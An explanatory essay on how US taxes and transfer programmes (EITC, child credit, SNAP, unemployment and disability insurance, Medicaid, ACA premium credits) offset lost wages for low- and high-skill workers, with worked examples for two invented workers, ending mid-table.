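# How US taxes and transfers absorb wage losses among low- and high-skill workers, and what this means for the cost of automation

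## What a wage shock is and how its offset is measured

A worker in the United States who loses a dollar of pay rarely loses a full dollar of income. Income tax falls along with earnings, food aid may rise, and a household whose income drops far enough can qualify for public health coverage. The government therefore absorbs part of the loss. Its share depends on the worker's income, family and state, and on whether the worker took a pay cut or lost the job. Economists use the term *fiscal incidence* for who ultimately bears the cost of a tax or receives the value of a benefit. The same idea can be applied to a lost wage, to measure how much of the loss falls on the household and how much on the public budget.

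A *wage shock* is a change in pre-tax pay or employment that comes from outside the household. Automation and import competition can cause one. So can a new minimum wage, which raises pay but is useful to researchers because they know the date it took effect. A parent who cuts her hours to look after a child also loses pay and may collect some of the same benefits, but those benefits may have influenced her choice of hours. A researcher who counted her case could therefore mistake a cause of the lost pay for a response to it.

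The government's share can also come about in two ways. An *automatic response* is a change in taxes or benefits under existing law, without a new decision by lawmakers. The other way is emergency legislation, and the two are easy to confuse in the totals. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal current transfer receipts* series, all government social benefits to persons fell from $4,567 billion in 2021 to $4,013 billion in 2022. Much of that drop came from the expiry of temporary pandemic measures that Congress had added. Treating the 2021 peak as the automatic response to lost work would therefore badly overstate that response.

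### The offset rate

The *offset rate* is the number of cents in each dollar of lost pre-tax wages that higher benefits and lower taxes make up:

**offset rate = (rise in cash benefits + rise in medical benefits + fall in taxes) ÷ fall in pre-tax wages**

Suppose a worker's pay falls by $2,000 a year. Her food benefits, which count as cash, rise by $300, her tax bill falls by $400, and her medical benefits do not change. The offset rate is 700 ÷ 2,000, or 35 percent. She is $1,300 worse off and the public budget is $700 worse off. These losses add up to $2,000 because the budget covers the part of the lost pay that the household does not bear. For a given pay cut, a higher offset rate therefore means a smaller loss for the household and a larger one for the budget.

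The terms in the formula can also be negative. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a federal payment to low-paid workers, goes only to people with earnings, so a parent who loses her job and earns nothing for a whole year also loses the credit, which reduces the offset.

Medical benefits are harder to fit into the formula than cash. When a household gains coverage under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the government pays doctors and hospitals rather than the household. The formula counts the coverage at its cost to the government, but the household may value it at more or less than that.

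Employer health insurance also makes the offset rate harder to measure. An employer's contribution to a group health plan is part of what a worker earns but not part of her wage, and the national accounts list it separately as a supplement. If she loses her job and its insurance and then enrols in Medicaid, the numerator includes her new coverage, but the denominator omits the insurance she lost. The offset rate is then too high unless the researcher adds the employer's contribution to the loss.

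The formula also counts only the worker's taxes and transfers. If the employer's profits rise because its wage bill fell, the government may recover some of its loss through taxes on those profits.

### A pay cut and a lost job

Two invented workers make the next distinction concrete. Worker A has no college degree, is the single parent of an eight-year-old and earns $32,000 a year in a state that expanded Medicaid to cover more low-income adults. Worker B is a single graduate without children who earns $90,000. Neither has any income besides wages. Each faces one of two shocks, a 10 percent pay cut or a year without work:

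| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax pay | $32,000 | $90,000 |
| Loss from a 10 percent pay cut | $3,200 | $9,000 |
| Loss from a year without work | $32,000 | $90,000 |

It is tempting to treat the year without work as ten pay cuts in a row. The tax and benefit rules do not work like that. Write B(w) for the cash benefits that a household receives at a wage w, M(w) for its medical benefits and T(w) for its taxes. When the wage falls from w₀ to w₁, the offset rate is

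**{[B(w₁) − B(w₀)] + [M(w₁) − M(w₀)] + [T(w₀) − T(w₁)]} ÷ (w₀ − w₁)**

For the pay cut, w₁ is nine-tenths of w₀, so the offset depends only on the rules that apply between $32,000 and $28,800 for A, and between $90,000 and $81,000 for B. For the lost job, w₁ is zero, so the offset depends on every rule that applies between the old wage and zero. B may then qualify for programmes that would exclude her even after a large pay cut. Unemployment insurance does not quite fit the notation, since it depends on losing a job rather than on earning a low wage, but it widens the gap between the two offsets because it can pay out after the layoff and normally pays nothing after the pay cut.

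The narrow band makes the offset on a pay cut erratic. Some benefits have an *eligibility cliff*, an income level at which a household gains or loses the whole benefit at once. If a $1,000 pay cut takes a family below the cliff and makes it eligible for $4,000 in coverage, its offset rate is 400 percent. A neighbour who takes the same pay cut but started $2,000 further above the cliff is still above it and gets nothing. The average of the two rates may be accurate for the government budget, but it doesn't describe either household.

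The distinction between pay cuts and lost jobs also matters for whole labour markets. If a hundred workers like A all take a 10 percent pay cut, they lose $320,000 between them. If ten of them instead go a year without work and the other ninety are unaffected, the loss is also $320,000, but the government budget may absorb a different share of it. The offset rate for the group is a weighted average, s × (offset on pay cuts) + (1 − s) × (offset on lost jobs), where s is the share of the lost wages that came from pay cuts. Two studies can therefore find different offset rates and both be right if one covers an event that mostly cut pay and the other an event that mostly cut jobs.

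### The average wage including the unemployed

To measure a shock to a group, researchers need one number for what the group earns. Vergara (2022), in *Minimum Wages and Optimal Redistribution*, divided workers by education. *Low-skill workers* are those without a college degree and *high-skill workers* those with one. The labels are statistical, and a master electrician without a degree counts as low-skill. For each group Vergara calculated the average pre-tax wage of everyone in the labour force, counting the unemployed as earning zero:

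**average wage including the unemployed = hourly wage × weekly hours × employment rate × 52**

The employment rate is the share of labour-force participants who have a job, so it excludes people who neither work nor look for work. The figures below are averages over US states and the years 1997 to 2019, in 2016 dollars.

| | Low-skill | High-skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $11.55 | $29.73 |
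| Weekly hours | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Employment rate | 93% | 97% |
| Average annual wage including the unemployed | $19,397 | $61,401 |
| Share of the group in the labour force | 61% | 78% |

(Multiplying the low-skill averages together gives about $19,450 and not $19,397, because the average of many products differs a little from the product of the averages.)

The low-skill wage looks strikingly low, partly because of how Vergara chose the sample. Vergara was studying minimum wages, which have little effect on well-paid workers without degrees, and so included employed low-skill workers only if their wages fell in the bottom half of the distribution. Both skill groups also exclude the self-employed, veterans and anyone aged 15 or under. The $19,397 is therefore a fair estimate for the low-paid half of the labour market, but not for Americans without degrees in general.

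Vergara had a theoretical reason for the measure. In the paper's model, people decide whether to look for work based on the pay on offer and their chance of getting a job. The average after-tax wage, counting the unemployed as zeros, is what a participant can expect, so a change in it summarizes the change in workers' welfare. The measure is less useful for questions about the public budget because it doesn't separate wage changes from employment changes. Small percentage changes in the two add up, so a 5 percent fall in the hourly wage lowers the average by 5 percent, as does a 5 percent fall in the employment rate. A researcher who sees only the average therefore cannot tell a pay cut from a layoff, even though their offsets differ.

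### The three government accounts

On the government's side, Vergara used accounts of income maintenance benefits, medical benefits and gross federal income taxes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the US national accounts, publishes all three. Its *County Personal Income* (2026) defines the two benefit accounts and gives their totals for 2024, and its *State Personal Income and Employment* (2024) defines the tax account and gives totals for 2023.

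Researchers express an account *per working-age person* by dividing its total by the number of people of working age, whether or not they work or receive the benefit. The table uses 210 million, a round figure for the number of Americans aged 16 to 64. Using 215 million instead would lower each result by a little over 2 percent.

| Account | Year | US total | Per working-age person |
|---|---|---|---|
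| Income maintenance benefits | 2024 | $343.0 billion | about $1,630 |
| Medical benefits | 2024 | $2,076.2 billion | about $9,890 |
| – Medicare | 2024 | $1,102.4 billion | about $5,250 |
| – Medicaid | 2024 | $938.2 billion | about $4,470 |
| Gross federal income taxes | 2023 | $2,543.9 billion | about $12,110 |

Vergara's averages for 1997 to 2019 were $1,057, $4,541 and $7,179, again in 2016 dollars. Inflation accounts for part of the gap between these and the current figures, and the medical account has also grown much faster than prices.

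*Income maintenance benefits* are means-tested cash and food aid plus refundable tax credits. A means-tested benefit is available only to people whose income, and sometimes wealth, is below a limit. A refundable credit pays out even to people who owe no tax. The largest item in 2024 was the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, at $97.4 billion, followed by the EITC at $69.4 billion. Supplemental Security Income, which goes to people who are old, blind or disabled, came to $65.1 billion, nearly a fifth of the total, and most of its recipients have little wage income to lose. Cash welfare for families was $24.5 billion.

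*Medical benefits* are publicly funded health care. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, makes up 53 percent of the account and Medicaid 45 percent.

*Gross federal income taxes* are federal personal income tax liabilities before refundable credits are subtracted. The agency counts the entire EITC as a benefit, including the part that only cancels tax the worker would have owed, so the credit belongs on the benefit side of the offset. The gross figure also includes tax that is later refunded. In 2023 it was $2,543.9 billion, refunds were $285.1 billion and the net figure was $2,258.8 billion. A worker who loses her job in June has usually had too much tax withheld from her pay since January, and she gets the excess back the following spring. The gross figure includes that excess, so it understates the fall in her taxes.

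The three accounts leave out several payments and taxes that matter to a worker who has lost pay. Unemployment insurance, $36.4 billion in 2024, is recorded separately, though it may be the largest payment a newly laid-off worker receives. Tax credits for private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act are counted as "other" transfers rather than medical benefits. Social Security, which pays disability as well as retirement benefits, is a separate account of $1,448 billion, so disability insurance paid to a laid-off worker does not appear in income maintenance. The tax account omits state income taxes, $493.8 billion in 2023, and Social Security and Medicare payroll taxes, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis treats as insurance contributions. The three-account measure therefore tends to understate what households recover. A full offset rate would include unemployment insurance in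 cash benefits, and payroll and state income taxes in taxes.

The figures are also due to change in September 2026, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis plans to revise state personal income for 2018 to 2024 and publish the first annual figures for 2025 (*Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the Regional Economic Accounts*, 2026).

### Where the per-person figures mislead

The most obvious problem is Medicare, which makes up more than half of the medical account but mostly serves people too old to be counted in the working-age population. "Medical benefits per working-age person" therefore largely measures how many old people there are for each younger one. *The Great "Transfer"-mation* (Fikri, Eckhardt and Glasner, 2024) found that ageing was the main driver of growth in government transfers since 1970. The share of Americans aged 65 and over rose from 9.8 percent in 1970 to 17.3 percent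 in 2022, and inflation-adjusted Medicare spending per person in that age group rose from $7,000 in 1990 to $16,000 in 2022. Across counties, transfers per head grew fastest where the population aged fastest, while growth in poverty was not strongly related to growth in transfers.

Researchers can account for a steady national trend by comparing places within the same year. They need to do this because the trend is large relative to the effects they are looking for. Medicaid spending rose from $938.2 billion in 2024 to $1,010.7 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal current transfer receipts* series for that programme. That is an increase of $345 for each working-age person. By comparison, a 1 percent fall in Vergara's low-skill average wage is $194.

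Comparing places does not help if the shock changes who lives where. *Place-Based Consequences of Person-Based Transfers* (Hershbein and Stuart, 2022) compares US metropolitan areas that lost more jobs with those that lost fewer, using 359 areas and five recessions from 1973–75 to 2007–09. Almost a decade after a recession ended, an area with a 5 percent greater loss of employment was still receiving 2.4 percent more in transfers per resident. Those transfers replaced about one-eighth of lost earnings soon after the recession and about one-sixth a decade later. This is only part of the offset because it leaves out taxes.

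Unemployment insurance rose and then faded, and nearly all of the lasting increase in transfers came from Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid. The harder-hit areas had also become older than the others, and Hershbein and Stuart attribute much of the long-run rise in Social Security and Medicare to that shift in age. The one-sixth is therefore a sound measure of how far transfers cushion a place, but it is not the offset rate for a laid-off worker who stays there. If she is 35, having older neighbours does not qualify her for Medicare.

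The choice of wage measure can also distort the offset rate. The average wage includes the unemployed but leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, while the benefit totals still include them. At the rates in Vergara's table, 61 of every hundred low-skill people are in the labour force and about 57 have jobs. Suppose five lose their jobs. If they keep looking, 52 of the 61 participants are employed, and the average wage falls by about 9 percent. If they stop looking, 52 of the remaining 56 are employed, and the average falls by less than 1 percent. Employers' payrolls shrink by the same amount in both cases, and the five may be drawing the same food aid and Medicaid. Using the second figure as the wage loss would make the offset rate about thirteen times too high. Dividing wages, like benefits, by the working-age population avoids this error because both measures then cover the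 same people.

Averaging a benefit over everyone also hides who received it. A rise of $120 per working-age person could mean that one person in fifty gained $6,000, or that one in five gained $600. Both cost the government the same amount, but in the first case a few households recover a large part of a lost salary, and in the second many recover a little. The accounts also don't record education. Vergara therefore treated all income maintenance benefits as if they went to low-skill workers, which is a reasonable approximation for SNAP but doesn't help with income tax. To find separate offset rates for people like A and B, researchers need *microsimulation*, which means using a computer to apply tax and benefit rules to a sample of real households.

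Some of the regional data contain assumptions that can be mistaken for findings. Tabulations of tax returns arrive late, so for the most recent years the Bureau of Economic Analysis extrapolates each state's share of federal income tax in line with its wages. If wages in one state fall 5 percent relative to other states, its estimated tax falls by the same relative amount, whatever its residents actually paid. Because the tax is progressive, the actual fall could well be larger.

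County figures rely even more on such shortcuts. For 2022 and later years, the Bureau of Economic Analysis divides each state's unemployment insurance payments among its counties in proportion to their number of unemployed people. In states that do not report Medicaid payments by county, it divides Medicaid in proportion to cash welfare for families. If unemployment insurance rises with unemployment across counties in 2023, that is therefore partly a result of the agency's method.

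Local figures for each benefit programme no longer exist for the most recent wage shocks. Studies of imports and industrial robots have typically compared *commuting zones*, groups of counties that each form one local labour market, and they need county data on each programme to see which benefits responded. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists the county table of transfer receipts, CAINC35, as discontinued in November 2024. *Transfers, deficits, and your community*, by EIG, a Washington research group that had based its work on ageing and transfers on that table, points out that nobody can separate a county's Medicare from its Medicaid or income maintenance after 2022. EIG expected the same to hold for states, but the Bureau was still citing individual lines of the equivalent state table in April 2026. A researcher who wants to know which programmes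 absorbed a wage loss in 2025 can therefore compare the fifty states, but not the several hundred local labour markets that the earlier studies relied on.

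## Cash and food benefits: who receives more when pay falls

Seven programmes account for most of the cash and food aid that an American worker might gain or lose when her wages change. Losing her job can increase her food aid but eliminate two tax credits.

The table gives the main rules. The tax credit amounts for 2026 come from *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), the IRS's yearly list of inflation adjustments. The food aid amounts come from *SNAP* (2026), a US Department of Agriculture memo that took effect on 1 October 2026.

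| Programme | Amount | Income limit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITC, unmarried parent of one | up to $4,427 a year | $51,593 a year | any year with earnings |
| Refundable child credit | 15% of earnings above $2,500, up to $1,700 per child | requires earnings | until the child turns 17 |
| SNAP, two people | $562 a month minus 30% of net income | 130% to 200% of the poverty line, depending on the state | three months in 36 for many adults without work; otherwise no fixed limit |
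| Supplemental Security Income | up to $994 a month | about $2,073 a month in earnings | while disability (or old age) and low income last |
| Family assistance | set by each state | set by each state | 60 months in an adult's lifetime, or fewer |
| Unemployment insurance | about half of former pay, up to a state cap | none | up to 26 weeks in most states |
| Social Security disability insurance | 90%, 32% and 15% of successive bands of average past earnings | $1,690 a month in earnings | until recovery or retirement age |

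### The tax credits

The EITC grows with the first dollars a worker earns, stays level for a while and then shrinks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (2026), from the research arm of the US Congress, sets out the 2026 rules for unmarried workers:

| | No children | One child | Two children | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-in rate | 7.65% | 34% | 40% | 45% |
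| Earnings at which the credit peaks | $8,680 | $13,020 | $18,290 | $18,290 |
| Maximum credit | $664 | $4,427 | $7,316 | $8,231 |
| Income at which it starts to fall | $10,860 | $23,890 | $23,890 | $23,890 |
| Phase-out rate | 7.65% | 15.98% | 21.06% | 21.06% |
| Income at which it reaches zero | $19,540 | $51,593 | $58,629 | $62,974 |

For a parent of one child earning E dollars, with no other income, the credit is therefore:

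- **0.34 × E**, up to $13,020 (the phase-in)
- **$4,427**, from there to $23,890 (the plateau)
- **$4,427 − 0.1598 × (E − $23,890)**, from there to $51,593 (the phase-out)

For a worker with one child, the effect of a pay cut on the Earned Income Tax Credit depends on her starting pay. In the phase-out range, her credit rises by about 16 cents for each dollar of pay she loses. On the plateau, her credit stays the same. In the phase-in range, she loses 34 cents of credit on top of each dollar of lost pay.

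Worker A, the single parent on $32,000, receives an earned income tax credit of $3,131. If her yearly earnings shrank gradually, the credit would rise to $4,427, level off, and fall below $3,131 only once she earned less than about $9,200. If she lost her job and earned nothing all year, she would get no credit. Congress designed the credit to encourage people to take jobs, so it cannot also insure them against having no work.

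The IRS also pays the credit late, as a lump sum after the worker files her tax return. A parent without work throughout 2026 still receives the credit for her 2025 earnings in spring 2026 and doesn't lose it until spring 2027.

Workers without children get little from the EITC. They must be between 25 and 64 to qualify, and their maximum credit is $664. Families with children received 96 percent of all EITC dollars for 2023. Two low-skill workers who take the same pay cut can therefore recover very different amounts, depending on whether they have children.

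The child tax credit works similarly. It is worth up to $2,200 for each child under 17 and first cancels any income tax the parent owes. The IRS then pays out what remains, up to 15 cents for each dollar of earnings above $2,500, with a maximum of $1,700 per child. A parent of one child needs about $13,800 in earnings to get the full $1,700, and a parent with no earnings gets none of it.

### Food aid

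SNAP has no phase-in, so it does the most for a household with no income at all. The programme assumes that a household can spend 30 percent of its net income on food, and it makes up the difference between that sum and a maximum benefit:

**monthly benefit = maximum benefit − 0.3 × net income**

Net income is a household's income minus 20 percent of its earnings, a standard deduction ($217 a month for one to three people), and any housing costs that exceed half of what is left after those first two deductions. The housing deduction, called the "excess shelter" deduction, is capped at $769 a month unless someone in the household is elderly or disabled.

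These deductions determine how much of a pay cut SNAP makes up. When a worker loses a dollar of earnings, her income after the earnings deduction falls by 80 cents, and her SNAP benefit rises by 30 percent of that, or 24 cents. If she also has excess shelter costs below the cap, the 80-cent drop makes another 40 cents of her rent deductible, so her net income falls by $1.20 and her benefit rises by 36 cents instead of 24.

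To qualify for SNAP under the standard federal rules, a household must have gross income of no more than 130 percent of the poverty line, or $2,345 a month for two people, and net income of no more than 100 percent. Its savings and other liquid assets may not exceed $3,000. But states may use looser rules, known as broad-based categorical eligibility, which allow a gross income limit of up to 200 percent of the poverty line. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), 43 states used this option in June 2026, and nearly all had dropped the asset test.

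The looser limit removes most of an eligibility cliff. A parent of one with $1,400 in monthly housing costs would qualify for about $2,800 a year in SNAP at the federal limit of $28,140 in annual earnings. In a state that keeps the federal limit, she gets nothing if she earns slightly more. Where the limit is 200 percent, the benefit shrinks gradually as her earnings rise.

The Trump administration plans to all but eliminate that option by regulation, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP’s “Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility” Supports Working Families, Older Adults*. The organisation, a Washington research group that favours a larger safety net, estimates that about 6 million people would lose food aid.

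### What the 2025 budget law changed

Congress narrowed eligibility for SNAP in Public Law 119-21, the budget law of 4 July 2025. Under the old rules, adults aged 18 to 54 without disabilities or dependent children could receive SNAP for only three months in any 36 unless they worked or trained for at least 20 hours a week. The law extended this time limit to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had recently left foster care, while adding one for Native Americans. These changes took effect at once, but households were affected only as states implemented them.

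Tighter rules for waiving the time limit matter more in places that lose jobs. States could previously request a waiver for areas where jobs were scarce, and could cite unemployment 20 percent above the national average as evidence. In April 2025, 27 states had such waivers for at least part of their territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025). An area now needs an unemployment rate above 10 percent, with a looser test for Alaska and Hawaii. If a factory closure raised local unemployment from 4 to 9 percent while the national rate was 4.5 percent, the area could have received a waiver under the old rules but not under the new ones. As a result, food aid automatically offsets less of a local wage shock.

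In *Estimated Effects of Public Law 119-21 on Participation and Benefits* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new time-limit rules would reduce SNAP participation by 2.4 million people in an average month between 2025 and 2034. About 1 million of them are adults without dependents who would have had a waiver or exemption under the old law, and about 800,000 are aged 55 to 64. The Congressional Research Service puts the ten-year federal saving from these rules at $68.6 billion, out of $186.7 billion for all the nutrition changes.

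Congress also moved part of the cost to the states. Washington still pays for all SNAP benefits, but from 1 October 2027 a state's share will depend on its payment error rate, which measures overpayments and underpayments:

| State's error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with very high error rates, about 13.3 percent or more, get an extra year or two before they must pay a share of benefits. The federal share of administrative costs had already dropped from 50 to 25 percent on 1 October 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that benefit cost-sharing would save the federal government $40.8 billion over ten years. About $35 billion of this is spending the states would take over. Most of the rest comes from states cutting benefits or leaving the programme, which the agency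 expected to end food aid for 300,000 people in an average month.

The caseload has fallen faster than that. In the first eight months of data under the new law, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted more than 4 million fewer recipients, compared with an average of 42.4 million in fiscal year 2025. It argues that states are already reacting to the payments they will owe, which the Congressional Budget Office did not expect before 2028. This is plausible because error rates from 2025 and 2026 determine the first payments. But the 4 million also includes people who left because they found better-paid work, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

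### Unemployment and disability insurance

Unemployment insurance has no means test, so graduates with savings qualify on the same terms as anyone else. Workers must have enough recent earnings and have lost their jobs through no fault of their own. States set the formulas, and most pay about half of the former weekly wage, up to a cap.

High earners recover a smaller share of their pay because benefits are capped. With a cap of $600 a week, a worker reaches the maximum at a wage of $1,200 a week, or $62,400 a year, and any pay above that is uninsured. Worker B, the graduate on $90,000, earned about $1,731 a week and would get back 35 percent of it, while Worker A would get back half.

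State rules can affect unemployment benefits as much as the worker's wage does. In 2025 Florida paid no more than $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks. At that maximum for 12 weeks, A and B would each collect $3,300, which is 10 percent of a year's pay for A and less than 4 percent for B.

Social Security disability insurance pays more and lasts far longer, but a layoff alone does not qualify anyone for it. The applicant needs a medical condition that prevents substantial work and that doctors expect to last at least a year or result in death. Payments start after a five-month wait. In 2026 the monthly benefit is 90 percent of the first $1,286 of average past monthly earnings, 32 percent of earnings between $1,286 and $7,749, and 15 percent of the rest. If A and B had always earned the equivalent of their present wages, A would receive about $1,600 a month, or 60 percent of her pay, and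 B would receive about $3,150, or 42 percent.

Disability insurance is expensive for the government because people can stay on it for years. Half a year of unemployment insurance for A costs $8,000 under the half-pay formula, while disability insurance would cost about $19,000 every year, possibly until she retires. A wage shock can therefore cost much more in the long run if even a small share of displaced workers move onto disability insurance.

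Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is only for people who are disabled, blind or at least 65, so a healthy 40-year-old who loses her whole salary gets nothing from it. An individual recipient may own no more than $2,000 in countable assets. SSI ignores the first $20 of monthly income and another $65 of earnings, then reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar earned. A recipient who loses $100 a month in pay from a part-time job therefore usually gets $50 of it back in higher benefits.

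Family assistance, formally Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), does little for either worker. The federal government gives each state a fixed grant that does not grow when more parents lose their jobs. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, by Wu and Meyer (2023), reports that Indiana pays a family of four at most $346 a month. Adults there can receive it for only 24 months, compared with the federal limit of 60. Fewer than 1 percent of Americans receive TANF.

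### Who claims

All these formulas describe what workers are entitled to, but many people never claim their benefits. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the federal debt, reports that nearly 80 percent of eligible people received the EITC in 2020. Incomplete take-up reduces both the benefits workers gain and the benefits they lose after a wage shock. Someone who never claimed the EITC gets no help from it after a pay cut and loses no credit if her job disappears.

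Evidence on education comes from Indiana, which handed its welfare casework to IBM in 2007. IBM replaced local caseworkers with websites and call centres in two-thirds of the counties before the state halted the rollout in 2009. Wu and Meyer compared those counties with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in SNAP and 24 percent in TANF.

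The new system mostly deterred less needy people among new applicants, but among existing recipients who had to prove their eligibility again, it mostly removed people with less education, lower incomes and higher rates of disability. Laid-off workers start as new applicants and become existing recipients if they stay out of work. Paperwork may therefore do the most harm to low-skill workers who have been unemployed for a long time and whose other support has run out. Indiana's system was unusually bad, though, so the size of the drop there is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary state.

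### The cash line for workers A and B

The calculation below assumes both workers claim everything they are entitled to. They live in a state with a SNAP income limit of 200 percent of the poverty line and no asset test. The state's unemployment insurance pays half of former wages for 26 weeks, up to $600 a week. A spends $1,400 a month on rent and utilities and does not receive family assistance. Neither worker is disabled. The year without work is a full calendar year.

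When A earns $32,000, her income is $8,110 into the EITC's phase-out range, so her credit is $4,427 − 0.1598 × $8,110 = $3,131. At $28,800, it is $4,427 − 0.1598 × $4,910 = $3,642. The pay cut therefore raises her credit by $511, but in the year without work she loses the entire $3,131.

A's standard deduction is $24,150, which leaves $7,850 of taxable income and $785 of tax. The child credit cancels this tax, and the IRS pays her the remaining $1,415. After the pay cut, her tax before credits is $465, which leaves $1,735 of the credit. The IRS pays at most $1,700 of this, so her payment rises by $285. If she has no earnings, she loses the $1,415.

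**A's SNAP.** Unemployment insurance counts as income, but the 20 percent earnings deduction does not apply to it. Monthly figures, rounded to the dollar, are:

| | Old wage | After pay cut | On unemployment insurance | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $2,667 | $2,400 | $1,333 | $0 |
| After earnings deduction | $2,133 | $1,920 | $1,333 | $0 |
| After standard deduction | $1,916 | $1,703 | $1,116 | $0 |
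| Excess shelter deduction | $442 | $549 | $769 | not needed |
| Net income | $1,474 | $1,154 | $347 | $0 |
| SNAP benefit | $120 | $216 | $458 | $562 |

Over a year, the pay cut raises her food aid by $1,152. In the year without work, she receives $458 a month for six months and $562 a month for the other six. That totals about $6,119, or $4,683 more than before.

**Unemployment insurance.** A receives $308 a week for 26 weeks, or $8,000. B receives the $600 maximum, or $15,600 in all.

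B earns too much for the EITC or SNAP both before and after her pay cut. If she is laid off, her unemployment insurance of $2,600 a month is still too high for her to receive any SNAP benefit. Once it ends, she qualifies for the one-person maximum of $306 a month, but because she has no child and no job, the time limit stops her benefit after three months, for a total of $918.

| Change over the year | A, pay cut | A, no work | B, pay cut | B, no work |
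|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITC | +$511 | −$3,131 | $0 | $0 |
| Refundable child credit | +$285 | −$1,415 | $0 | $0 |
| SNAP | +$1,152 | +$4,683 | $0 | +$918 |
| Unemployment insurance | $0 | +$8,000 | $0 | +$15,600 |
| **Total** | **+$1,948** | **+$8,137** | **$0** | **+$16,518** |
| **Share of lost pay** | **61%** | **25%** | **0%** | **18%** |

Cash and food aid therefore offset much more of A's loss when she takes a pay cut than when she loses her job. They offset more of B's loss when she loses her job, and almost everything she receives is unemployment insurance.

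A's 61 percent offset depends heavily on her state. If the state used the federal SNAP limit, she would earn too much for food aid both before and after the pay cut. Only her tax credits would change, and her offset would be 25 percent. If she lost her job, the stricter limit would raise her offset to about 30 percent, because she would start with no food aid and gain the whole benefit. Her offset rate would be higher even though her household would be poorer.

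The cash offset also depends on the date of the layoff. Suppose A loses her job on 1 July and returns at the same wage a year later. She still loses $32,000, but she earns $16,000 in each of two tax years and keeps both credits. Under 2026 rules, the credits total $3,144 more over the two years than if she had kept working, instead of $4,546 less. Her cash offset is 49 percent rather than 25 percent.

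Including unemployment insurance in the total also obscures how little the other programmes add in the calendar-year case. After A lost $32,000 in pay, her lost credits would offset nearly all of her extra food aid, so the income maintenance account, which excludes unemployment insurance, would rise by only $137.

In a second calendar year without work, unemployment insurance has run out. A would have about $760 more in food aid and credits than when she was working, or 2 percent of her lost wage. B would have nothing because she has already used her three months of SNAP.

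## Medical benefits: coverage gained and lost with income

Medical benefits tend to change in jumps, because a programme either covers a person or doesn't, while most cash benefits change by a few cents for each dollar of lost pay. Whether a wage loss changes a worker's coverage depends on her income, children, state and previous insurance.

### Medicaid's income limit

Forty states and the District of Columbia have expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. They cover nearly all adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line, according to *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026), a chart from Families USA, which campaigns for wider coverage. In 2026 the limit is $22,025 a year for one person and about $29,863 for a parent with one child. States apply it to current monthly income, so in practice the limits are about $1,835 and $2,489 a month.

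Worker A's pay cut from $32,000 to $28,800 takes her from $2,137 above Medicaid's income limit to $1,063 below it. A 5 percent cut would have left her above the limit.

If Medicaid costs the government m dollars a year for each adult and the income limit is L, a worker with no other public help towards her insurance has a medical offset rate of:

- **m ÷ (w₀ − w₁)**, if her old wage w₀ is above L and her new wage w₁ is not
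- **0**, if both wages are on the same side of L

The examples below assume that m is $7,000. *CBO's Baseline Projections of Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance* (Swagel, Dunbar and colleagues, 2026) puts federal Medicaid spending at $708 billion in 2026 for 82 million enrollees, or about $8,600 each. That average includes elderly and disabled people, who cost far more than most workers, but omits state spending. With m at $7,000, the medical offset to A's pay cut would be 219 percent if she had no public help before.

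The jumps average out across a large group. Suppose 1,000 single parents of one child earn wages spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000, and those above the Medicaid income limit get no public help with insurance. Cutting each parent's pay by $1,000 moves 50 of them below the limit. If all 50 enrol, the government spends $350,000 more, which offsets 35 percent of the $1 million in lost wages. The other 950 parents gain no coverage. The same cut for 1,000 graduates earning $80,000 to $100,000 would not increase Medicaid spending.

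Seven states, including Texas and Florida, have not expanded Medicaid at all, and Georgia, Tennessee and Wisconsin have expanded it only in part. In most of these ten states, a healthy adult without children cannot get Medicaid even with no income. Parents can, but in Texas only if their income is below a small fraction of the poverty line.

Children's coverage responds less to a low-paid parent's wage loss because the limits are higher. Through Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, nearly every state covers children in families with incomes up to at least twice the poverty line, or $43,280 for a family of two. A's child therefore has public coverage before and after the pay cut. States must also keep a child enrolled for 12 months even if the parent's income rises, as Georgetown CCF's *CMS Releases Guidance on 6-Month Medicaid Renewals for Expansion Adults* (2026) points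 out. (CCF is Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, which opposes the recent Medicaid cuts.)

Vergara found no clear change in medical benefits as a whole when minimum wages rose. That total can hide a large response among adults who qualify for Medicaid through the expansion, because they make up only 17 million of its 82 million enrollees, according to Swagel and colleagues.

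### Premium credits

People who earn too much for Medicaid and have no affordable employer plan can buy insurance on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. A federal tax credit limits what they pay for a benchmark plan:

**credit = benchmark premium − (required share × income)**

To get the credit, they must have an income between 100 and 400 percent of the poverty line. Congress suspended the upper limit and lowered the required shares in 2021, but these enhanced credits expired at the end of 2025. Enrolment for 2027 opened on 1 November 2026 without them, according to KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026), from a health policy research group. TSGAC (2026), a committee that advises on tribal self-government, compares the old and new shares:

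| Income, as a share of the poverty line | Required share of income, 2021–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 133% | 0% | 2.10% |
| 133–150% | 0% | 3.14–4.19% |
| 150–200% | 0–2% | 4.19–6.60% |
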